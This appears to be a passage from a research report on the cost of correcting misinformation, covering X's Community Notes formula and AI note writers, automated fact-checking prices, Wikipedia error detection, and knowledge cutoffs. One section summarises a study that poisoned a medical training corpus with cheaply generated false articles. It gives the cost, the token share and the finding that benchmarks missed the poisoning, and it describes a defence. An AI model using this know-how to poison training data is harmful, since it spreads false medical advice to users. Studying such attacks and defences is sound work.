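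So some of the time that editors spend on a dispute is useful, though the reverts themselves probably aren't. Having editors from opposing sides isn't enough to get the benefit. Wilkinson's page had editors from both sides but few experienced ones to hold them to the rules, and for the last weeks of the campaign readers saw whichever version was in place when the administrator locked the page.

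## Can Community Notes keep up with false posts?

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by reaching agreement, outlasting the other side or asking an administrator to step in. X, formerly Twitter, uses a formula. Its Community Notes system, launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to other people's posts. A correction appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

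The human writers and raters are unpaid. Newcomers can only rate notes at first, and may write their own once their ratings have matched the final outcomes often enough (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). In the pilot, X displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings, and raters tended to favour their own political side. X then adopted a formula meant to separate a note's general helpfulness from its political appeal.

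### A formula for agreement

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core of the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the same for every rating, and i_u is higher for more generous raters. The program uses past ratings to infer where each rater stands on a scale of opinion (f_u), and it places the note on the same scale (f_n). *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that in practice this scale closely follows politics, with the left negative and the right positive. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures the support that neither generosity nor politics explains. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several smaller checks.

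Take an invented note about a tax bill. All 30 left-leaning raters call it helpful and all ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful, so it would win a simple vote with 75%. If μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, the program can reproduce these ratings with a helpfulness score of 0.2 and a political position of −0.625:

| Raters | μ + i_u | i_n | f_u × f_n | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
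| 30 on the left | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 × −0.625 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 on the right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 × −0.625 = −0.5 | 0 |

The note fails on both helpfulness and political position. Support from another 30 left-leaning raters wouldn't change that, because the program would attribute it to politics.

A note that both sides rate at 0.9 on average has a political position of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.6, above the 0.40 it needs to appear. But the program also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, roughly by multiplying them by k/(k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. With ten ratings, the note scores 0.32 and doesn't appear. It needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and with 40 it scores 0.49.

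This adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. About a third would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had.

The formula measures agreement, which a true note can fail to get. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim started with screenshots of the Associated Press's website taken while the vote totals were updating. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed it. People and AI programs wrote notes, but none passed.

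### Most notes never appear

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed all 1.76 million notes users had submitted by March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Using data up to January 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues report that 8.3% of notes became visible and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings.

Many of the proposed notes that never appear are no loss. In some, the writer argues that the post needs no correction, and several writers often propose corrections to the same post. One account that seems to be automated submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which 3.1% appeared. Counting posts is more useful than counting notes. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note got a visible one.

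DDIA also found that the share of English notes that appeared fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share that nobody had rated rose from 8% in 2024 to 17%. These figures probably exaggerate the decline, since DDIA downloaded its data in mid-March 2025, when some of the year's notes were only days old. Still, even before X let AI programs write notes, people were writing them faster than others were rating them.

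### Fifteen hours or 14 days

Estimates of the delay vary widely because researchers timed different events. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary, Renault and colleagues (2024) found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. DDIA gives an average of 14 days for 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

DDIA measured how long notes took to reach publication "in a definite way". X can change a note's status for two weeks after the note is written, and then locks it. The 14 days are therefore probably the time until a note's status became final, not the time until readers first saw it. DDIA confuses the two by also calling the figure the time a note takes to go live, as does the AFP news report by Chopra (2025), *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*.

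Averages also make the typical delay look longer than it is. In the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, half of the notes that received a verdict got it within about six hours of being written, but the slowest tenth took around 45 hours or more. Those slow notes pull the average up to 21 or 22 hours, fairly close to the 26 hours that Mohammadi and colleagues report.

### What a note does to a post

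*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) covers 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without a visible note into a comparison that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. They used the difference between the post and its comparison after that point to estimate the note's effect.

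| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two repost figures imply that even a note that stopped every repost after it appeared would have prevented only about a quarter of a post's reposts, so adding notes quickly matters more than wording them persuasively.

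Not all of the 40,078 posts got notes, which reduces the overall effect further. If all the posts had been equally popular, the notes would have cut reposts across the whole group by about 2%. The true figure may well be higher, since posts that get notes are probably more popular than average, and some of the posts without notes presumably didn't deserve a correction.

### AI writers arrive

In September 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes. Each program must first pass quality checks on 50 trial notes. X then limits it to at most 500 notes a day, depending on how raters receive its work. The notes carry an AI label, and volunteers rate them under the same formula as notes written by people.

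| Period | Which AI notes | Share of submitted notes | Share of visible notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| March 2026 | All AI accounts | 12.7% | – |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% |
| Mid-May 2026 | All, including joint notes | – | 53.6% |
| June 2026 | X's own program | 41% | 52% |

The first two rows come from R Street, and the eight accounts from the news site Indicator. The mid-May figure comes from an online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which recorded a peak of 58.84% on 5 May. The tracker includes joint notes, which a language model drafts and human contributors then rate and refine. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this process. The May figures cover only visible notes, but X's program alone wrote 41% of submitted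 notes in June, so AI's share of submissions at least tripled between March and June.

Indicator described the people in charge as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By autumn it was clear that X itself was the biggest operator. DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The June figures come from the Community Notes team's paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

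X's program, the Community Writer, chooses posts from lists that grow when users request a note or ask X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. In June the longest list held 682,889 posts. The program shortlisted 116,649 of them and drafted notes for 76,787. It submitted notes for 8,981 posts, and notes became visible on 946.

As a result, readers see more corrections. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of visible notes, from people and programs together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

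### Are the AI notes any good?

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same group of posts, although only 814 of the posts had both an AI note and a human note.

Politically neutral raters preferred the AI notes by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning raters by almost as much, and right-leaning raters by only about 0.01. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and neutral language. But they also more often said that the AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26% of critical ratings on posts with both kinds of note), often because the program had treated a joke as a serious claim and corrected it.

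Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human ones. The program could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. Having few ratings lowers a note's adjusted score. A note with an underlying score of 0.5 would score 0.35 with 22 ratings and fail, but 0.43 with 51 ratings and pass. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

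Li and Bakker's comparison shows a modest advantage for AI notes over human notes on the same posts. R Street's results show a much larger advantage across all posts, with 18.0% of AI notes appearing, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street's comparison is less fair because AI writers choose their posts and largely avoid the cryptocurrency scams on which many human notes fail.

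R Street is a think tank that uses the study to argue against European-style rules for online content, for federal law that would override state AI regulation, and for keeping Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The study's data are public and its counts look sound, but its estimate of the money saved is generous. It values all 31,464 AI notes at $577,000 to $3.4 million in professional labour, at 20 minutes to two hours each. Only 5,673 of them had appeared, and at the same rates those are worth about $104,000 to $625,000.

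All these studies measure what raters like, which isn't the same as accuracy. A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, which Miller and colleagues cite, judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out before AI programs could write notes.

### The shortage moves to the raters

Every note needs people to rate it, however easy it is to write. R Street counts 304 ratings on AI notes for each AI note that appeared, and 908 ratings on human notes for each human note that appeared. It assumes a rating takes 90 seconds, so volunteers spend 7.6 hours per visible AI note and 22.7 hours per visible human note. These totals include ratings on notes that did not appear and probably some made after a note was visible. Even so, deciding whether a note should appear takes far longer than the 20 minutes to two hours that R Street assumes for writing it.

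AI writers do use less of this time per visible note. In June, X's program produced 52% of visible notes with 22% of the ratings, so each of its visible notes took about a quarter as many ratings as other visible notes did. This is partly because the program deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

If every note needed as few ratings as those from X's program, the same volunteers could support about 2.4 times as many visible notes as they did in June. Beyond that, the number could grow only if people rated more or the formula required less. The real limit may be lower, because X's program already picks the posts on which notes are most likely to succeed. Ratings don't increase with the number of false posts, although note writing now does.

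Laprevotte proposes a less demanding rule, under which X would also publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X had already published. When run on the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 visible notes to X's 91,670, an increase of 39% without any extra ratings. Among users X had picked at random to rate notes, 86% of verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X itself chose to publish.

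The looser rule would also make it harder for manipulators to suppress true corrections but easier for them to promote false ones. In Laprevotte's tests of the present system, one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could push through 4.0%. With the new rule added, one account could block 5.6%, and five could push through 17.7%.

R Street suggests letting AI programs rate notes too, with their ratings counting less than people's. That would remove the shortage of raters, but programs would then be judging notes written by programs, and readers would have less reason to trust the result.

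### Can volunteers police a handful of programs?

Raters can keep any AI-written note from appearing, and an AI writer whose notes are rated poorly is allowed fewer notes per day. AI accounts can write notes but not rate them, so they can't vote for their own.

But most ratings come from a minority of the people enrolled. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had supplied roughly 80% of the ratings. The busiest raters were also more partisan than the rest. When the team reran X's published code without some of these busy raters, the set of visible notes changed substantially, and whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen people.

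X also builds its program to win those people's approval. Miller and colleagues describe a version of Grok that they trained on past notes and ratings, and other models that discard drafts unlikely to succeed. This should weed out rude or badly sourced notes, but it could also produce mistakes that raters tend to miss, such as a link to a respectable source that doesn't quite support the claim. Ninety seconds isn't long enough to read a source carefully. A program that writes half of the visible notes could repeat such a mistake thousands of times, far more often than a human writer would.

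Raters can only judge notes that get written, so they wouldn't notice if X's program neglected a subject. Only human writers or rival programs could then supply the missing notes. X has published the program's code and prompts, so outsiders can at least look for deliberate omissions.

Rival programs cost money to run. For DiResta's election bot, reading posts on X would mean paying X for access. She describes the job as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". The bot also has trouble reading official sources because many state and local government websites block automated visitors.

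### Fewer people keep writing

Human writers were already leaving. Indicator reported in 2025 that between 30,000 and 40,000 people had written at least one note in each month of 2024, and that the number had mostly fallen since. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, 63% were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

X launched Grok in November 2023, between those two groups, and users can now ask it about a post instead of waiting for a note. Indicator suggested that this could speed up the decline, but it didn't measure Grok's effect. Volunteers also had other reasons to leave, including that most of their notes never appear. Indicator's author and two colleagues compared people whose first note had just passed the threshold with people whose first note had just missed it. They estimated that passing made someone 5% more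 likely to write again.

Some volunteers use Grok themselves. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok's account on X as a source.

The AI writers haven't clearly driven human writers away either. R Street found that people submitted a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, but that was before X's program accounted for over half of the visible notes. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that nobody was looking at those posts, or that some people had stopped writing notes.

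X recruits note writers and raters from the same pool, and many people may rate notes for the chance to write them. Writers who quit may therefore stop rating too, which would make their loss more serious.

### Meta and TikTok

Other companies have copied the system. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and in April 2025 rolled out its own notes, based on X's open-source software. TikTok has a similar programme called Footnotes, and reported that it had tens of thousands of contributors within its first year.

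Much less is known about how well these copies work. Laprevotte, citing a March 2026 document from Meta's Oversight Board, reports that 6% of proposed notes on Meta's platforms appear, a lower rate than X's. Neither Meta nor TikTok has published its algorithm or its contributors' ratings (public comment to the Oversight Board, 2025). Almost everything in this section about X depends on data that X releases for free, and no outsider could repeat the work for Meta or TikTok.

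### Do notes reach training text?

When a Wikipedia editor corrects a page, the next crawl copies the corrected text. A Community Note, however, appears beside a false post and doesn't change its wording, so a crawler that copied the post without the note would collect only the falsehood.

Common Crawl probably contains few false posts from X or the notes correcting them, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load X's posts. X also forbids other developers from training large models on its content. But a false claim that starts on X can spread to news sites, blogs and forums, which crawlers do copy, and the note doesn't appear there.

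Anyone can download the notes from X as a data file. As DDIA explains, the file doesn't include the posts, and since X ended free bulk access in 2023, researchers without paid access have to look them up one at a time. A model trained on the file alone might learn from a note that a photograph dates from 2019 without learning which photograph it was or what claim the note corrected.

X is better placed because it has both the posts and the notes. It already trains its special version of Grok on Community Notes data, but the goal is to write notes that people will rate as helpful. The model may also learn some of the corrected facts, but Miller and colleagues didn't test whether it became less likely to repeat the false claims.

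A note can also embarrass the person who posted a falsehood into deleting it. Miller and colleagues cite research by Chuai and colleagues in which a note raised the odds that users would delete a misleading post by 103%. If five in 100 such posts would have been deleted without a note, nearly ten would be deleted with one. Deletion keeps the post out of later crawls, but not out of copies made before the note appeared.

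## How far can automated checking lower the cost?

Volunteers can check only a small part of the public text, but a program can check every sentence. If the program finds an error on a public page and an editor fixes it, everyone benefits. If a developer runs the program on a private copy of the web, only that developer's models benefit, but the developer can change the text without having to persuade anyone.

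### How a program checks a claim

*FactAlign* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which follows two earlier systems, FActScore and SAFE. A language model splits a text into short statements that are each true or false on their own, then writes a search query for each one. A search tool returns passages, and a model judges whether they support the statement.

For example, the program splits the invented sentence "The bridge, which Anna Holt designed, opened in 1931" into one claim about the designer and one about the date. The judge marks the date as unsupported if the search returns a local history page that gives 1932, or if it returns nothing useful. "Unsupported" can therefore mean that a claim is false or that the search failed.

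In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of automated fact-checking depends on the search for evidence. They tested a small open model on 293 claims, first with a little evidence selected by human annotators and then with the full collections, which included some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On real-world claims, accuracy was only 65% with the selected evidence, so it fell to between 36% and 48% when the model had to search. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

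Other errors came after the search succeeded. One test claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was wrong, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A built-in rule caught the mismatch but changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Larger models would probably do better, although ten models from eight families also withheld verdicts or gave replies that the rules overturned.

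### The price of one check

Judging a claim is cheap when someone else supplies the evidence. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two commercial models on 495 claims supplied with their evidence. Jev, which returns a verdict and a probability but no text, cost about five cents per 1,000 claims, while GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, cost $8.93 per 1,000.

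Jev and Astra both scored about 73–74% on a measure that weights supported and unsupported claims equally, so guessing would score 50%. But Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra approved 14%. This may not be Astra's best performance, because Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, told it to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Other prices fall in the same range. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that an AI judge costs about 0.3 cents and takes about two seconds per fact, while an expert takes six minutes. Those six minutes would cost 73 cents at the US federal minimum wage, and few experts would work for that wage. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes a checker for claims about images, reports 1.3 cents per claim in model fees, plus 0.3 cents for an image search. Collecting the web pages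 can add as much as five cents per image, unless the operator uses a free tool.

In automated checking, web searches can cost more than judging the articles. For *VEX-Bench* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues had language models write false news articles and an AI agent check them. An article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. About two-thirds of the checking cost went on web searches, or four or five searches per article at 2.5 cents each. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 to 169, mainly because some models write far more cheaply than others.

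The average is close to Brandolini's factor of ten, but it leaves out failed attempts at planting and the cost of checking true articles. Suppose one in 20 false articles gets into a corpus, so each one that gets in costs 29 cents to plant. If one article in 100 is false, the checker spends $17.86 to find each false one. The ratio is then about 60, not counting the cost of correction.

### Looking for errors in Wikipedia

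A checker can avoid paying for web searches by looking for pairs of statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other, since at least one of each pair must be wrong. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a Stanford system that does this. The team ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and the team confirmed 23 of those by hand.

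That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 5.0%, and CLAIRE presumably missed some contradictions. In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were about numbers, and 42% of those numbers differed by one, often in a date. CLAIRE raised false alarms when it mixed up people who share a name, treated rounding as a contradiction or compared facts from different years.

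Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. The researchers had given them articles with several known contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary page might be smaller. In December 2025 The Signpost noted that the browser extension from the study didn't seem to be available yet.

Every day for a month, the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page (*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, 2025). Editors award featured status to about 0.1% of articles, after a review that covers accuracy. ChatGPT found a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. It reported 56 errors in all, of which Bayer confirmed 38 (68%) and corrected 35.

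Some of the errors were old. In 2020, an apparent vandal had given a 67-storey New York skyscraper 70 floors, and the number had stayed for five years. ChatGPT also made mistakes. It flagged a video game's sales figure as unsupported by its source, but the source, an article mostly about another game, did contain the figure. Bayer often spent considerable time learning about a subject before he could judge an alleged error.

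That time becomes the main expense if editors use such tools on every article. Semnani and colleagues' estimate for the whole encyclopedia implies that it contains about 2.4 billion facts. At CLAIRE's rate, a full search would produce about 150 million flags. If an editor needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 12.6 million hours, or about six years of all the editors' time at the two million hours a year assumed earlier. Editors would do more good by starting with the most-read pages.

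Automated flags created work for staff at Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students edit Wikipedia. Software flagged some articles as machine-written, and staff found that more than two-thirds of these contained plausible sentences that the cited sources didn't support. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the editors had probably spent creating them.

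### What a corpus filter measures

Developers already run programs over every page in a corpus, but they check the form of the text. Graf and colleagues explain that the language filter for the Dolma 3 corpus keeps a page if a small model gives it more than a 65% chance of being English. Another rule requires a page to contain at least two very common words, such as "the" and "of".

The quality filter is a fast, simple program that scores a page from its words and short phrases, and the passing score varies by topic. Suppose someone changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a sentence about Australia's capital. Only one word in several hundred changes, and "Sydney" is as typical of good writing as "Canberra", so the score hardly moves. To catch the change, a filter would need the name of Australia's capital to check against, and a similar fact for each of the other sentences it checked.

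A blocklist instead excludes text according to who published it. It is cheap and works well against a network like Pravda, but it misses occasional errors on good sites. Whoever makes the list also decides which publishers to distrust. TildeOpen's developers relied on EU sanctions, so governments made that decision, while a developer who bought NewsGuard's ratings would leave it to a company.

Blocking whole categories of site loses a lot of accurate text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile, a well-known training corpus, came from unmoderated web sources. Dropping those sources would remove a lot of sound medical information and still leave errors in the moderated ones. Even the medical database PubMed includes papers that recommend outdated treatments.

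### Medical falsehoods for five dollars

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber, Yang and colleagues, describes a test attack on The Pile, a training corpus. They picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents. They used GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours, then swapped some of them into the corpus and trained models on it.

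In the first tests, according to TechSpot, researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the chosen topics with misinformation. The resulting models produced more misinformation on those topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. The team then tried a smaller share. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

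The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the poisoning. Instruction tuning didn't repair the models, though it removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model the size of Llama 2 70B would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. This assumes the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, so the estimate could be lower if a fixed number of documents is enough whatever the size of the corpus.

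The $5 covers only writing the articles, because the team put them directly into the corpus. Getting 2,000 documents in through web comments would cost about $15,000 at the one cent per attempt assumed earlier.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues screened the models' answers instead of the corpus. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If the graph doesn't contain the relationship in the answer, the program flags it. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct.

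The screen runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team's leader works. It needs so little computing power because experts have already established the facts in the graph. Few other subjects have such a database, and the screen would treat a true finding as an error if it were too new to be in the graph. The screen also leaves the model unchanged, so it has to check every answer for as long as people use the model.

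Checking a model's answers can miss some effects of training on false statements. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false capitals and used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose each country's capital from eight cards. With one small model, this training changed 18 choices from the correct capital to the planted false one. In 12 of those cases, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

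### Rewriting the corpus

A developer could also have a model correct the training text. Some developers already rephrase training text, but only for style, which leaves most planted claims in place. In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that his AI company, xAI, would use its Grok model to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result.

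At an assumed $1 per million tokens, rewriting ten trillion tokens would cost $10 million, which a large developer can easily afford. It costs so little because the model works from what it has already learned and doesn't search for evidence. A model that learned the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" from an old corpus would probably leave it in the new one. It might also change a true sentence to match an error it has learned.

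On disputed subjects, whoever writes the checking model's instructions decides what counts as an error. Wikipedia's editors also decide this, sometimes badly, but anyone can see the old version of a page and argue for restoring it. Outsiders could read Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac and complain. They can't read a private corpus, so they would have to infer the changes from the answers of a model trained on it. Publishing the instructions and a random sample of the edits would cost a developer very little and would let others check them.

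### The bill for ten trillion tokens

Checking every claim against evidence is much more expensive. A corpus of ten trillion tokens with one claim every 25 tokens would contain 400 billion claims, and checking them at one cent each would cost $4 billion. The next table uses the prices from earlier in this section.

| What the developer pays for | Price per claim | Cost for 400 billion claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
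| Jev's verdict, with evidence supplied | 0.005 cents | $19 million |
| An AI judge's verdict on a health fact | 0.3 cents | $1.3 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra's verdict, with evidence supplied | 0.9 cents | $3.6 billion |
| A full check at the assumed price | 1 cent | $4 billion |
| One web search, without a verdict | 2.5 cents | $10 billion |
| Six minutes of an expert's time at minimum wage | 73 cents | $290 billion |

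One cent is too little if each claim needs its own web search at that price. A developer could search a private copy of the web for much less, but then the evidence would come from the same text that needs checking.

The number of claims also depends on how finely the program splits the text. Semnani and colleagues extracted 89,300 facts from 10,000 short passages, or roughly one fact for every three to nine tokens. Splitting a whole corpus that finely would make the cost three to nine times as large.

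Sampling is far cheaper. If about 3% of claims are false and the checker makes no mistakes, a developer could check 10,000 random claims for $100 and estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The developer could do this for each major source and drop the worst ones. But a sample will usually miss a small set of planted documents. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the developer checks one document in 1,000, the chance of picking at least one of them is only 22%.

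A developer could instead check only the claims where errors matter most. Alber and colleagues' 60 medical topics account for 4.5% of the documents in The Pile. If they account for the same share of claims, checking those claims would cost $180 million. Checking only the 27.4% from unmoderated sources would cost about $49 million. Checking all 2.4 billion facts in English Wikipedia would cost $24 million. The developer could also save the verdicts and reuse them for the next corpus, though some facts go out of date.

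Checking claims with the cheap model first also saves money. Do Rosario and Atef accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and sent the other claims to Astra. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, or about $1.2 billion for the corpus, with roughly the same accuracy as Astra alone. But it let through 19% of unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14%, and choosing at random which claims to send to Astra worked about as well.

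### Checkers that share the error

A checker that searches the web may find sources that repeat the falsehood it is supposed to catch. While the peer-reviewed article that cited the bixonimania hoax was still in good standing, a checker could have used it as evidence that the disease was real. Bayer found a milder case in the article on the actor Chris Pratt, which said that *People* magazine had ranked him second among the sexiest men of 2014. ChatGPT flagged this as an error on the grounds that the magazine doesn't publish such a ranking. Bayer thought ChatGPT was probably right, but the HuffPost article in the footnote clearly supported the ranking, so he recorded the case as inconclusive.

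Asking a second model is of limited help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The figures from Do Rosario and Atef imply that Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims, Astra on 107, and both on 66. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 22. Some of the 66 may be mistakes by the human annotators, but a developer who trusted every verdict on which the two models agreed would still accept many wrong ones.

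### What false alarms cost

The same figures imply that Jev rejected 18% of the supported claims and Astra 27%. Astra let fewer bad claims through partly because it rejected more claims of every kind. Such false alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 33 of every 1,000 sentences are false, which is about the rate of contradictions in Wikipedia:

| | False sentences caught | True sentences flagged |
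| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 25 of 33 | 176 of 967 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 33 | 257 of 967 |

If each flag took five minutes to check, an editor using Jev would need almost 17 hours to find 25 errors, or 40 minutes per error. About half of CLAIRE's flags were correct, so each error would take about ten minutes to find. Many of the test claims came from AI-written summaries and answers, which may be harder to judge than ordinary sentences, so there could be fewer false alarms in practice.

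A developer with a private copy of the text can delete everything the program flags without having an editor review it. With Jev, that would remove about three-quarters of the false sentences and 18% of the true ones. A developer who already discards most of the web might accept losing those true sentences. But true sentences on obscure subjects would be the most likely to be deleted, because a search finds little to support them. Those are also the subjects where a planted page has the least competition from other pages.

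## Does correcting the text correct the model?

Correcting a public page doesn't change models that have already trained on it. It can change later models if the corrected text outweighs the old copies still in the training data. Developers also have several ways to change a finished model.

### Old copies in the archive

Developers still train on Common Crawl's old crawls, which keep errors that site owners have since fixed. FineWeb's developers combined 96 crawls and removed near-copies within each crawl, but not between crawls. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing near-copies between crawls had left worse text, with more advertisements and keyword lists. A page that stays online can therefore enter the corpus again with every crawl that captures it.

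Suppose a page contained an error in 36 monthly crawls and was correct in the next 12. If every copy passes the filters, the corpus holds three false copies for each true one. The corrected page would have to stay online for another two years before the two versions were equally common.

A program that removes near-copies between crawls wouldn't reliably help. The false and corrected versions differ by one sentence, so the program would probably treat them as the same document and might keep only the false one. A developer could set it to keep the newest copy from each web address, which should cost very little.

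That still leaves copies at other addresses. The coati's false nickname spread from Wikipedia to hundreds of websites, and editing the Wikipedia article didn't correct them. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) report in *Dated Data* that RefinedWeb, a corpus whose makers had excluded every page from wikipedia.org, still contained plenty of Wikipedia text copied from other sites. They also found that deduplication programs had missed some duplicates in training corpora that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

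### The stated date and the real one

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. Cheng and colleagues tested how well this date describes what a model has learned from Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted each version. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best.

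The open model RedPajama was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it was best at predicting versions of articles from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. So even if an editor corrected an article in 2020, a model whose developer dates its training data to 2023 could still mostly reflect the old version.

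For models trained on The Pile, the effective date of their Wikipedia knowledge did match the stated date of March 2020. The Pile includes that Wikipedia copy three times and comparatively little other web text. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a version of The Pile without the repeats, the effective date was earlier. Repeating a trusted, corrected copy is therefore a cheap way to outweigh old ones, at least for a source as well organised as Wikipedia.

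The problem has continued in newer models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked these models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the scores dropped. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's scores dropped for events after September 2023. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, close to the stated cutoff of November 2024.

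Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an early stage of training. But scores for five models from four companies fell within about a week of each other in February 2023, which suggests a shared cause, such as harder questions from that date on or less web text about later events.

A model's stated cutoff date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date, partly because developers may collect user feedback after the pretraining text ends. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular correction reached a model therefore has to test the model on that fact.

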